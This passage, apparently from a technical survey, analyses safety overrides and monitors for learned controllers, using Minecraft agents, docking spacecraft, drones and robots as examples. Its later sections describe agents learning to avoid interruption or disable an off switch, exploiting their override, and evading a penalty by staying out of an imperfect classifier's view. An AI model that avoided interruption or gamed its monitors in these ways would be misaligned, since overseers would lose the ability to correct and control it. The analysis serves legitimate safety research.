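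In one simulation, the emergency controller took over when the cart was 4 units from the centre. The cited formula for how far the model-based controller may stray is $\pi^2(\pi + \bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the strongest control input, which is always more than 31. With a threshold of 4, the model-based controller might itself cause emergencies, so the simulation demonstrates the switching but does not meet the conditions of the theorem.

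The network alone brought the pole upright in 10.3 seconds, the model-based controller in 20.2 and the complete tree in 14.8. Some of the tree's delay may come from the time limit, which in another simulation was 10 seconds, just before the network would normally have finished.

The proofs assume that the monitor always knows which region the state is in and that no outside force moves the agent. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, Sprague and Ögren (2023) later proved what they describe as the first general convergence theorem for behaviour trees in which controllers can run in cycles. The theorem also covers trees that combine black-box controllers with model-based ones.

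### How wide the margin must be

The lemma assumes that the emergency branch reacts at the next tick, but a real monitor may take several frames to fire. The designer can allow for this by treating the whole delay as one long step. Goecks and colleagues write that the Minecraft agent has no acceleration in MineRL, so it stops as soon as the program releases the keys and needs no braking distance. Its fastest movement, sprinting and jumping, covers 0.356 metres a frame. If the monitor takes five frames to react, the agent can travel for those five frames plus the one in which it crossed the line:

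$$d = (5 + 1) \times 0.356 \approx 2.1 \text{ metres}.$$

A margin of 1.3 metres would be enough if the agent only walked. The calculation must use the longest possible delay, since the lemma has to hold every time. Debouncing sets no fixed limit on the delay, because every missed frame restarts the count. Allowing for a delay of 15 frames would raise the margin to 5.7 metres, but this would still not guarantee safety because the delay could be longer.

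Wide margins also keep the agent away from useful places, such as bridges and lakeside paths. The KAIROS agent could not have applied a margin of 2.1 metres, because *danger_ahead* does not give the distance to the water.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, made a similar calculation for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Their simulations suggested that the robot would stray at most 0.681 metres if the trusted controller took over in time. The robot can travel 0.05 metres between decisions, so they set the switching threshold at 0.631 metres. In a later simulation with a deliberately under-trained policy, the robot strayed 0.936 metres on a track with sharp corners, which was within the limit but well beyond the prediction. They attribute this to corners that their earlier simulations had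 not covered. The 0.05-metre margin allows for the delay between decisions and does not compensate for this kind of error in the recoverable set.

### Rules for the hand-back

Designers have several rules to choose from, and most of them are better at stopping chattering than at ending a re-entry loop.

| Return control when | Stops chattering? | Ends a re-entry loop? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
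| The alarm clears | No | No | Nothing further |
| The agent reaches an inner margin | Yes, if the measurement changes smoothly | No | A measure of distance from danger |
| A minimum time has passed | Yes | No, but slows it | A bound on recovery time |
| A simulation finds the policy's next actions recoverable | Usually | No | A model of the machine and its surroundings |
| A person approves | Yes | Only if the person changes something | Someone available to decide |

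An inner margin also sets a minimum time between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this for a switch that changes when a score rises above $h$ or falls below $-h$. If the score can change by at most $L$ per second, crossing the band takes at least $2h/L$ seconds. By the same reasoning, if the Minecraft override takes control 2.1 metres from the water and returns it at 5 metres, the agent needs at least 0.4 seconds to trigger the override again. The proof requires a score that varies smoothly. An image classifier's confidence can jump from one extreme to the other in a single frame, so a band on that confidence doesn't guarantee a minimum time between switches.

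A minimum dwell time keeps the trusted controller in charge for a fixed period. Control engineers use it because switching between two stable controllers can make a machine unstable. Each controller may let an error grow briefly before reducing it, and if every switch happens while the error is growing, it keeps increasing. In their 2025 paper, Jäger and colleagues ran about 1.2 million simulations of the trusted controller and used the longest recovery, 12.45 seconds, as the dwell time. They also required the robot's predicted next state to be safe, because the timer could run out while the robot was still in danger.

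The long dwell time made the robot slower. On the track with sharp corners, it averaged 0.49 metres a second with the override and 0.73 with the fully trained policy alone. However, the policy alone strayed 1.4 metres from the path. On a gently curving track, where the override hardly acted, the two speeds were almost identical. Jäger and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the dwell time and partly to a cautious estimate of the recoverable set.

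Their 2026 design replaces the timer with an inner margin. It combines the robot's distance from the path and its heading error into a single number, $V(x)$, which falls steadily under the trusted controller whenever it is below a limit $c$. The learned policy regains control when

$$V(x) \le \alpha c, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Jäger and colleagues tested the design on a physical robot with a policy trained by imitation. They argue that switching is safe at any time once the robot is below the limit, but $V$ is certain to decrease only while the trusted controller is acting. After the policy regains control, safety depends on the monitor continuing to check every action the policy proposes.

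The same design has several trusted controllers and can switch between them during a recovery. This could also cause chattering, so the software switches only to a controller with a shorter worst-case recovery time. Because the number of controllers is finite, the switching must eventually stop.

### Reverse switching

In the original Simplex architecture, the main controller stayed disabled after a failure until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds an automatic return, called reverse switching, and retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the trusted controller is in charge. One of its rules for returning control simulates the network controlling the machine for a set number of steps and switches back if the monitor would not fire during that time. The paper uses ten steps for a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives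 insulin to patients with diabetes.

For a simulated rover, they used a simpler rule based on distance. The monitor fires if the next action would leave the rover too little room to brake, which at top speed means less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. Control returns when the nearest obstacle is at least

$$\underbrace{5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1}_{\text{five steps at top speed}} + \underbrace{0.2}_{\text{braking}} + \underbrace{0.2}_{\text{safety distance}} + \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{sensor gaps}} = 0.81 \text{ metres}$$

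away. The extra 0.4 metres ensures that the monitor will not fire again for at least four steps. Phan and colleagues report that the exact number of steps or distance made little difference in their experiments.

They also emphasise that the choice of reverse rule does not affect safety, because the monitor keeps checking the network after it regains control. This is true as long as the monitor is reliable. If the monitor sometimes misses problems, a rule that returns control more often creates more chances for it to miss one.

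Simulating ten steps ahead would not end the loop at the lake, because ten Minecraft frames last half a second and an agent ten metres from the water needs at least 28 frames to reach it. A longer simulation could predict the agent's next entry into the water, but then the arbiter would not return control to the learned policy, and the agent would stay on the beach under a fallback that has no further action to take.

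The rover's fallback does more to break a loop. It stops, picks a safe direction at random and drives that way until the rule allows control to return to the network. The network therefore resumes from a different place each time, and one of those places may eventually have a clear route to the target.

Human approval suits rare and serious events, such as a collision in which someone may be under the car. It would be impractical for a robot that triggers its override every few seconds, and the BASALT agent had nobody to ask. If the person only presses a button to resume, the agent goes back into the same situation, so the person has to choose another goal or route to end the loop.

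### What the policy does when it resumes

A policy without memory, such as the KAIROS navigation policy, will probably repeat its last choice if it regains control while the agent is facing the lake. Some policies choose actions partly at random, which helps a little, but one that turned away from the lake on one approach in 20 would still need 20 approaches on average. A more efficient remedy is for the escape to turn the agent away from the water before returning control, so that the policy at least starts from a different view.

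A recurrent policy, such as team Obsidian's, could in principle retain information about the lake, but the designer has to decide whether it keeps receiving images while the override has control. Without them, its memory still reflects the moment before the fall, whereas if it receives them, its memory fills with movements produced by the override, which may be unlike anything in its training.

A planner can have the same difficulty with a route calculated before the interruption. If the next point on the route is across the lake, an agent that resumes the old plan will walk back into the water. Calculating a new route from the current position helps only if the planner has recorded that the lake is an obstacle.

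The KAIROS agent may also be wrong about its position, because its odometry drifts whenever the agent is stuck. If the escape held the forward key for three seconds against a steep bank, the odometry would add 13 metres of walking that never happened. Every location on the map, including the pen, the animals and the lake, would then be off by 13 metres relative to the agent.

### Telling the planner about the interruption

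The most direct way to end a re-entry loop is to send the planner a message whenever the override acts. The planner can then mark the place as blocked and look for another route. If the map has a finite number of squares and every interruption marks at least one new square as blocked, the agent can be interrupted only a finite number of times before the planner either finds a route round the lake or establishes that none exists. If there is no route, the agent can look for another cave.

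The KAIROS agent had some of the necessary parts. It used a map to walk to the animals and the pen, and a designer could have made those walks avoid water recorded on the map. The navigation policy would have been harder to correct because it chose actions from the camera image and did not take the map as input. The arbiter would have had to move the agent somewhere else before letting the policy resume.

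Even a very small memory can keep a robot from repeating one failed response indefinitely. *A Neuromorphic Architecture for Scalable Event-Based Control* (2025) describes a robot controller that stores which of two escapes it used last and alternates between them. The robot turns right at the first obstacle, backs away at the next, and so on. This requires neither a map nor a planner, but the robot could still get caught in a longer loop if neither escape leads anywhere useful.

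Marking blocked squares works only if the marks are in the right places. With an odometry error of 13 metres, the planner might block a dry path and leave the lake open. The agent would then walk into the water again, and the next mark could be wrong as well. A designer who cannot trust the map can instead make the agent abandon its goal after, say, three interruptions. The agent may then give up on a cave it could have reached, but it will not spend the whole episode at one lake.

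## How an override changes what the policy learns

A policy that keeps learning while an override protects it might learn that walking into the lake makes no progress, which would end a re-entry loop without any map or counter. It might also learn to treat the lake as harmless, because the override always does the swimming. The outcome depends on whether the override acts during training, how the training software records its interventions, and whether the override is still there when the agent is deployed.

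*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested policies trained with and without an override, and deployed each with and without it. The policies were trained to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, round a figure of eight in five seconds. At each of 250 time steps, the policy earned up to 1 point for staying near the path. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits. The override was a safety filter that planned 20 steps ahead and changed each command as little as it could while keeping the drone within its limits.

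| | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | 200 | 222 |
| Trained with the filter | 214 | 31 |

The scores are averages over five training runs and 100 starting positions. Training with the filter also penalized each correction and started every episode in a state the filter could handle.

The KAIROS Minecraft agent belongs in the top left cell, because its escape from water played no part in training.

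### Adding an override after training

The drone policy trained without the filter lost 22 points when the filter was added. Part of the loss came from having to obey the limits, which this kind of policy broke on 83 per cent of its training steps. The policy trained with the filter scored 214 while obeying them, which suggests that the limits accounted for about 8 points of the loss and the poor fit between policy and filter for the other 14. The split is rough because individual scores varied by about that much. The poorly fitting policy also flew less smoothly, with commands that changed more than twice as fast.

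Another group trained without the filter but lost 0.1 points for every step outside the limits. It scored 210 when the filter was added after training, so the penalty removed most of the policies' mismatch with the filter. Flights with a real drone gave a similar result. Out of a possible 375, the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 264, the best policy trained with the filter scored 316, and one trained with only the penalty scored 312.

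Adding an override after training can do more damage in a contest, where hesitation loses games. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained policies with four conventional methods, tested each with and without a learned safety filter, and compared them with a policy trained with the filter from the start.

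| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Subtract a fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Cap the expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Adjust the penalty to meet a cap | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
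| Train with the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

In the first row, the filter lowered the robot's win rate by 22 percentage points without making it safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupts them often and makes them play worse. In a symmetrical version of the game, where both robots attack, adding the filter made all four methods safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. The win rates come from a tournament among these same methods, so they would be different against other opponents.

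The Minecraft agent's navigation policy may have had a milder version of this problem. People who walk round lakes seldom record themselves climbing out of one. The escape would therefore leave the agent on a bank with a view that was rare in the policy's training data, and the policy would not have learned which way to turn from there.

### Why dependence develops

The drone policy trained with the filter scored only 31 points without it. A version trained with a tenth of the penalty scored 213 with the filter but could not fly the course by itself. Without the filter it scored 11, which a perfect flight would earn in its first 0.22 seconds.

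Dependence of this kind follows from how the policy earns its reward. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the override carries out when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. If the override turns two proposals into the same action, both lead to the same reward and the same next state, so the policy learns the same value for each:

$$\phi(s,a_1) = \phi(s,a_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(s,a_1) = Q(s,a_2).$$

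When an override replaces a reckless action with a careful one, the policy earns the same reward for proposing either. For example, if the override converts "walk into the water" into "turn along the shore" at the edge of a lake, both proposals earn the same reward, and which one the policy learns to make depends on chance or on which is easier to learn.

Hamilton and colleagues studied dependence in 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, override and training record. Besides the pendulum, the tasks included docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres a second. Its speed limit is about 0.4 metres a second at 100 metres and falls as it approaches.

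The two learning algorithms were PPO, which is on-policy and learns from actions its current policy has just chosen, and SAC, which is off-policy and can also reuse experience from earlier policies. The overrides were Simplex switches or barrier filters, and each came in two versions, one that used a precomputed safe set and one that simulated a backup controller.

The training software handled interventions in one of three ways. It could ignore the intervention and store the policy's proposal with whatever happened next, store the same data but subtract a penalty, or store the override's action as though the policy had chosen it. Two further groups trained without an override, one of them with a penalty for actual violations. After training, each agent made 100 runs with the override and 100 without.

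The table gives the results for PPO in two-dimensional docking, with a switch that simulates its backup controller.

| Training | Docked, with override | Docked, without | Steps in violation per run, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| No override, violations penalised | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Override, interventions ignored | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| Override, interventions punished | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
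| Override, its action recorded | 0.02 | 0.00 | 90 |

An override that stops a reckless agent from crashing helps that agent whether or not training with the override made it reckless, so removing the override can lower success in either case. Hamilton and colleagues treat a large drop between the first two columns of their table as the sign of dependence, and they write that it can occur only in agents trained with an override. But the agents in the first row were trained without one, and their success still fell from 0.73 to 0.27 when the override was removed.

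A drop therefore measures how much the agent needs the override, but finding out whether training created that need requires a comparison between rows. Without the override, agents whose interventions were ignored docked slightly more often than agents trained with no override or penalty (0.34 against 0.27), so the override had not made them worse. But both groups did far worse than agents that had been penalized for real violations. Because the override kept the spacecraft safe during training, the agents missed the experience that would have taught them to slow down.

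An agent can also depend on the override even if it docks almost as often without it. With a switch based on a precomputed safe set, agents whose interventions were ignored docked in 85% of runs with the override and 83% without. Without the override, they broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average run.

In the pendulum task, PPO agents learned to depend on the override only if the software recorded the override's action as their own. The task already rewarded staying upright, so the agents learned to do what the override would otherwise have enforced. The docking task rewards getting closer, and because the algorithm discounts later rewards, it favours getting there quickly. An agent can then command full thrust all the way and leave the braking to the override.

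### Penalties for interventions

Punishing interventions breaks the tie between careful and reckless proposals. It worked in some of the docking experiments and failed in others.

| Task and override (PPO, interventions punished) | Docked, with override | Docked, without | Interventions per run, with | Steps in violation per run, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switch, precomputed set | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
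| 2D, switch, simulated backup | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108 | 148 |
| 2D, barrier filter, precomputed set | 0.93 | 0.80 | 199 | 153 |
| 2D, barrier filter, simulated backup | 0.95 | 0.77 | 205 | 156 |
| 3D, switch, precomputed set | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0 | 1 |
| 3D, switch, simulated backup | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| 3D, barrier filter, precomputed set | 0.89 | 0.89 | 65 | 6 |
| 3D, barrier filter, simulated backup | 0.03 | 0.00 | 727 | 78 |

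Hamilton and colleagues attribute the mixed results to chance in the training runs. The size of the penalty for triggering the override may be a better explanation. The agent lost 0.001 points for each intervention and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, and it earned 1 for a successful docking. An agent that triggered the override 108 times in a run would lose only about a tenth of a point, so it may have had little incentive to brake without the override.

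This could also explain why the same switch produced dependence in two dimensions and none in three. With the override active, agents trained without penalties scored about +2 in two dimensions, with 137 interventions per run, and −33 in three dimensions, with 153. Penalties of 0.001 cannot account for a score that low, so the three-dimensional override apparently let the spacecraft exceed the speed limit. If the same deductions applied during training, agents in three dimensions learned to slow down because their override gave them less protection from the larger penalty.

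The number of interventions is a useful warning sign because engineers can count them without switching the override off. In the table, agents that triggered the override about once a run or less were nearly as safe without it, while those that triggered it more than 100 times a run were not. The count is harder to interpret for barrier filters, which begin correcting before the agent reaches the safety limit. One group had 65 interventions a run but only 6 steps in violation without the filter.

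The last row shows a faulty override. It intervened at every step and prevented almost all docking. Even agents trained without it docked in only 3 per cent of runs when it was active, compared with 80 per cent when it was off.

Comparisons between override designs are less reliable than comparisons of the same agents with and without an override. Agents trained without an override should perform alike whichever design they are later tested against, but in two dimensions their unassisted success ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 across four groups, and from 0.68 to 0.93 for the groups with a violation penalty. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the switch with a precomputed set, but ten agents per group may be too few to rank designs that differ by this much.

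The conclusion that PPO is more prone to dependence than SAC is also doubtful. The developers of the environments designed the docking rewards for PPO. SAC agents seldom docked under any conditions, so removing the override could not lower their success rate much. But in two dimensions, SAC agents penalized for triggering the simulated-backup switch broke the speed limit on 341 steps per run when the switch was removed, compared with 15 for SAC agents trained without an override and penalized for violations.

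Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the size of the penalty directly. They subtracted an amount proportional to the square of the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a) \rVert^2.$$

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction lets training move the policy toward actions that need less correction. The docking penalty, by contrast, was the same for a slight excess of thrust as for a dangerous one.

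| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 eliminated the average loss in score from removing the filter, but lowered the score with the filter on by about 3 points. Scores at weight 10 still varied widely without the filter, so some flights probably went badly. Every policy sometimes broke the limits when it flew without the filter. A strong penalty let the policy complete the course without the filter, but only reduced its need for the filter to fly safely.

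### Recording the override's action

With PPO, storing the override's action as if the policy had chosen it did not teach the policy what to do on any task. These agents docked in at most 3 per cent of runs, and once the override was gone they let the pendulum fall after an average of 65 of the 200 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the record left the agents too little room to explore. There is also a mathematical problem. On-policy algorithms improve a policy by estimating

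$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ turned out than the policy's average in state $s$. The estimate is valid only if the policy $\pi$ really chose the actions. An override often chooses actions that the policy would almost never pick, and these distort the average. In one of the docking experiments, the override had to change the policy's commands by an average of 12.8, although thrust could only range from −1 to 1. The policy's outputs had evidently drifted far outside the usable range. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore state that on-policy algorithms must store the policy's own proposal, while off-policy algorithms can store either.

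For each intervention, the software could store both the override's action with its real outcome and the policy's rejected action with a simulated outcome. The policy could then learn, without crashing, that full thrust ends in a crash. Phan and colleagues used this method to retrain their neural controller, and Hamilton and colleagues describe it as future work. The method requires a model accurate enough to simulate the accident, and so far it works only with off-policy algorithms.

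### When dependence matters

Dependence on the override does harm only when the override fails, as it does when the monitor misses a danger. In the earlier example of independent failures, the agent entered only one lake in 20,000 without an alarm, because its policy walked into one lake in 1,000 and its monitor missed one in 20 of those. A policy that has learned to rely on the override may walk into every lake it meets. The same monitor would still miss one in 20, so the agent would enter lakes without an alarm 1,000 times as often.

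People also switch overrides off, as the companies did with Volvo's emergency braking in the Tempe test car. A team may also move a trained policy to a machine with a different override. A policy that depends on the old override would need retraining before the move, but its scores on the old machine would not show this.

### The filtered-environment theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter does not limit how good a policy can become, provided the filter remains in place after training. Many researchers have assumed that an override does limit this.

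Their theorem uses the viability kernel $K$, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. In a random environment, an action counts as safe only if every possible next state lies in $K$:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } K\}.$$

In every state of $K$, a perfect filter $\phi$ returns a safe action and leaves the policy's proposal unchanged if it is already safe. The filtered environment is the original one with $\phi$ built in, so the policy can propose any action, but only safe actions take effect.

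The theorem has three parts. Training in the filtered environment never causes a failure. Any learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges here. If a policy's expected reward in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then the policy and filter together earn an expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that is always safe.

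The proof compares two ways of calculating the best value of a state. In the filtered environment, the policy chooses from all actions and the filter acts on its choice. In the original environment, a safe policy chooses from the safe actions only. With $\gamma$ as the discount on later rewards and $V$ as the value of the next state $s'$,

$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

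The two sides are equal because, as $a$ runs through every action, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, repeating either calculation from any starting guess leads to a single set of values. The calculations are identical, so the best achievable reward is the same in both environments. (For continuous actions, the proof uses a supremum in place of the maximum.)

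The theorem is consistent with the docking results because it concerns agents that keep their filter. With the override active, agents whose interventions had been ignored docked in 92% of runs, about the same as the 91% for agents that had learned to obey the speed limit. The two groups differed only when Hamilton and colleagues removed the override. Under the theorem, a policy can depend on the filter and ignore safety completely. For example, a policy that proposes walking into the lake is optimal in the filtered environment if the filter always turns the agent along the shore.

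### How well the assumptions hold

A perfect filter has to rule out any chance of failure. If every action carries some tiny risk, for example because wind gusts have no maximum strength, no action counts as safe and $K$ is empty. Engineers can assume a bound on the disturbance, but the theorem then holds only when the disturbance stays within it.

The filter must also be the least restrictive one. A rule that keeps the Minecraft agent 2.1 metres from water stops it from crossing any bridge narrower than 4.2 metres. Training under this rule could produce the best policy that never uses such bridges, which might be much slower than the best safe policy. The faulty docking override, which intervened at every step, is an extreme example.

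The output of the theorem's filter depends only on the current state and the proposed action, but a latched escape, once triggered, replaces safe key presses as well as unsafe ones until the agent reaches land. A designer could make this an ordinary learning problem again by adding to the state the bit that records whether the escape is active. An algorithm could then converge, but only to the best behaviour possible with that escape.

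The filter also needs access to the state, whereas the KAIROS classifier had only small images. The filter has to stay fixed too, so adjusting the alarm threshold after training voids the guarantee for the existing policy. Finally, the result is asymptotic and doesn't bound how long training takes, and the convergence proofs it relies on do not cover most large neural networks.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks for safe learning. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive round a circle inside a walled square. One filter simulated a learned fallback for up to 100 steps and checked that the car could reach a standstill. The car had no violations with this filter in five training runs of either task. A second filter relied only on a network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations,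 though fewer than the unfiltered methods had. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and those trained with the simulating filter earned clearly more on the circle task.

The count of zero violations covers only training on the task itself, which took 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The fallback had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, and Oh and colleagues do not count its failures. Such failures are acceptable for a simulated car, and one fallback can serve many tasks. A team without a good simulator would have to find another way to train the fallback.

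### Later results with learned filters

Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to games between two players. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The guarantee does not cover an opponent that breaks the rules.

Their experiments included such opponents. In the symmetrical game, the strongest rival won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against the policy trained with the filter, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. Even with the filter, the robot broke a safety rule in 10 per cent of games. Against a person, a real robot with the filter succeeded in 7 of 10 games as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The best alternative succeeded in 5 and 6, too small a difference to prove much with so few games. Wu and colleagues did not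 report how their policy performed without the filter, so we don't know how much it depends on it.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, applied the same approach to a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints, using neural networks for both the safety estimate and the filter. In simulation, the robot had to walk while keeping every part of its body out of a protected region. Its safety rate was 99.95 per cent, and it kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without a filter. The 3 per cent loss is consistent with the theorem, which compares a filtered policy with the best safe policy, not with an unrestricted one. Zhang and colleagues also state that the theorem does not guarantee their robot's safety, because a learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

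Their filter also handles a case that the theorem excludes, in which the robot is already certain to fail. They trained it to minimise

$$\lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big[Q_h(s,a) + \delta\big]_+,$$

where $Q_h$ is the worst harm predicted after action $a$, $\delta$ is a safety margin, and the bracket counts only when it is positive. While a safe action exists, the filter looks for one close to the policy's proposal. If none exists, a large $\lambda$ makes it favour the least harmful action. After a strong push, the humanoid gave up its balance and fell away from the place where a person would be standing.

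### Safe interruptibility

Besides coming to depend on its override, an agent might learn to avoid being interrupted, a risk that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside. This reduces the reward from outdoor work, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even on dry days. An agent might also learn to disable its off switch.

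"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines interruptions by a trigger, an imposed behaviour, and a probability of obeying that rises towards 1 during training. A learner is safely interruptible if it still converges on the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted. The paper proves that Q-learning, a common off-policy algorithm, has this property under suitable conditions. Sarsa, a similar on-policy algorithm, needs a small change to have it.

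After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the two algorithms move their estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it actually does. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, which an override may have chosen. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa replaces that action with one the policy would have chosen.

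Suppose the Minecraft agent can walk round a lake, which is worth 6 points, or wade in. Once it is in the water, continuing to the other side is worth 10 points, but the override nearly always returns the agent to where it started. Each move reduces later rewards by a tenth.

| Learner | Action stored | Value of wading | Value of walking round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one carried out | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 6 | Wade |
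| Sarsa | The one carried out | 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.86 | 6 | Walk round |
| Q-learning | The one proposed | 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.86 | 6 | Walk round |

In the first row, the agent learns from the rare moments when the override does not act that crossing is worth 10. Safe interruptibility therefore produces a re-entry loop, in which the agent keeps wading in and the override keeps taking it back. Sarsa learns that wading does not get it across and takes the dry route. Q-learning does the same if the software records the actions the agent proposes, because the override then becomes part of the environment, as in the filtered-environment theorem.

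Whether an agent should learn from interruptions depends on what they are for. If a person stops a robot for reasons unrelated to its job, such as rain, the robot should not change how it works. If a safety override is permanent, the agent should account for it, or it will plan routes it can never complete. Designers can also add an intervention penalty to give the agent a reason to avoid being interrupted.

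The definition describes what the agent learns in the long run and does not make the agent safe before then. To learn the value of uninterrupted behaviour, the agent must sometimes ignore the interruption, which would be unacceptable if the interruption prevents a fatal accident. The definition also doesn't require the imposed behaviour to be safe. Finally, although an agent that is indifferent to interruptions has no reason to disable its override, it also has no reason to protect the override from accidental damage.

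### Policies that exploit their override

An override may also do something useful that the policy cannot do, in which case training can reward the policy for triggering it. Suppose the escape holds down the forward and jump keys until the agent reaches land. An agent that steps into the lake facing the far shore will then be carried across. If training subtracts 1 point per second, and the escape takes 20 seconds while walking round the lake takes 60, using the escape saves 40 points. A penalty for triggering it would have to exceed 40 points to make walking the better choice. An escape that always swam to the nearest shore would remove this incentive, because it would return the agent to the side it came from.

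The KAIROS policy had no chance to learn this trick, but the docking agents did something similar on a smaller scale. In two-dimensional docking with the simulated-backup switch, agents whose interventions had been ignored took an average of 483 steps a run, while agents that had learned to obey the speed limit took 709. Both groups had the override active and docked about equally often. The faster agents apparently approached at the highest speed the override would allow and relied on it for braking. The drone policies with weak penalties relied on their filter even more. In both experiments the policies used the override in place of careful control, but neither paper reports a policy triggering its override to reach somewhere it could not have reached without it.

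A penalty can encourage another kind of exploitation if the monitor is unreliable. The penalty applies when the monitor fires, so the policy can reduce it either by staying out of the water or by avoiding detection. If the monitor is an image classifier, an agent that looks at the sky while it swims may avoid the penalty. If the classifier detects bright lakes but misses dark ones, training will push the policy towards dark lakes. The monitor's miss rate would then rise during training, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

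The docking and drone experiments could not reveal this problem because their monitors used measured or simulated positions and speeds and had no comparable blind spots. In a simulator, designers can avoid it by basing the penalty on the true state, such as the game's record of whether the agent is in water, and using the classifier only to trigger the override. They would still need to measure the classifier's misses again on the finished policy, since the agent will visit different places under that policy than under the initial one.

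## Overrides on agents built on language and vision-language models

Teams that build agents on a large language model rarely train the model themselves, so they usually add the override to a policy that was trained without it. A large language model is a network trained to continue text. To make one act, a program describes the situation in words, prompts the model for a command and carries it out. A reply can take several seconds, which is long enough for a Minecraft character to die in lava.

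### Mindcraft's coded modes

Mindcraft is open-source software that lets a language model play Minecraft. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham et al., 2025) describes 47 commands that the model can issue, such as giving four oak logs to a named player. Hand-written code then does the walking, digging and crafting. This reverses the division of labour in the 2021 agent, where a hand-written state machine chose the subtasks and a learned network did the walking.

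Modes run beneath the commands. They are small coded behaviours that constantly check the surroundings and respond without consulting the model. The `self_preservation` mode responds to drowning, burning, lava and damage at low health, but not to hunger. Other modes free a stuck character or pick up items. The project notes *2026 05 19 mindcraft ce persona society gameplay research* (2026) recommend that other projects copy this arrangement on a small scale, with a few safety-critical reflexes controlled by the program and an explicit policy for interruptions.

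Mindcraft's program has much better information than the 2021 classifier had. Lemonade's *Mindcraft*, a guide to running the software with a local model, reproduces the status report that the program sends to the model. The report names the blocks at the character's legs and head. A program with this information can tell that the character is under water without interpreting an image.

However, the override's priority is weaker. According to the same log, the model can switch any mode off with one command. It can also use `!stay` to keep the character in place and pause every mode, even indefinitely. The prompt also instructs the model not to refuse requests, so a player could drown the character by telling it to stay at the bottom of a lake. Pausing some modes makes sense, since a character on guard duty shouldn't wander off to pick up an item, but a designer could easily exempt `self_preservation`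 from both commands.

White and colleagues write that the model receives feedback on its commands through execution logs. Their main text mentions "default behaviors" once, in a list of additional modules, and doesn't explain which commands a mode can interrupt or what information the model receives afterwards. If the log left out a rescue from lava, the model would receive only a new position and a lower health figure, and could send the agent back into the lava repeatedly.

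The paper's tests measure performance in cooking, crafting and construction. They do not count deaths or compare characters with and without their modes, so this override's value is as uncertain as that of the 2021 water escape.

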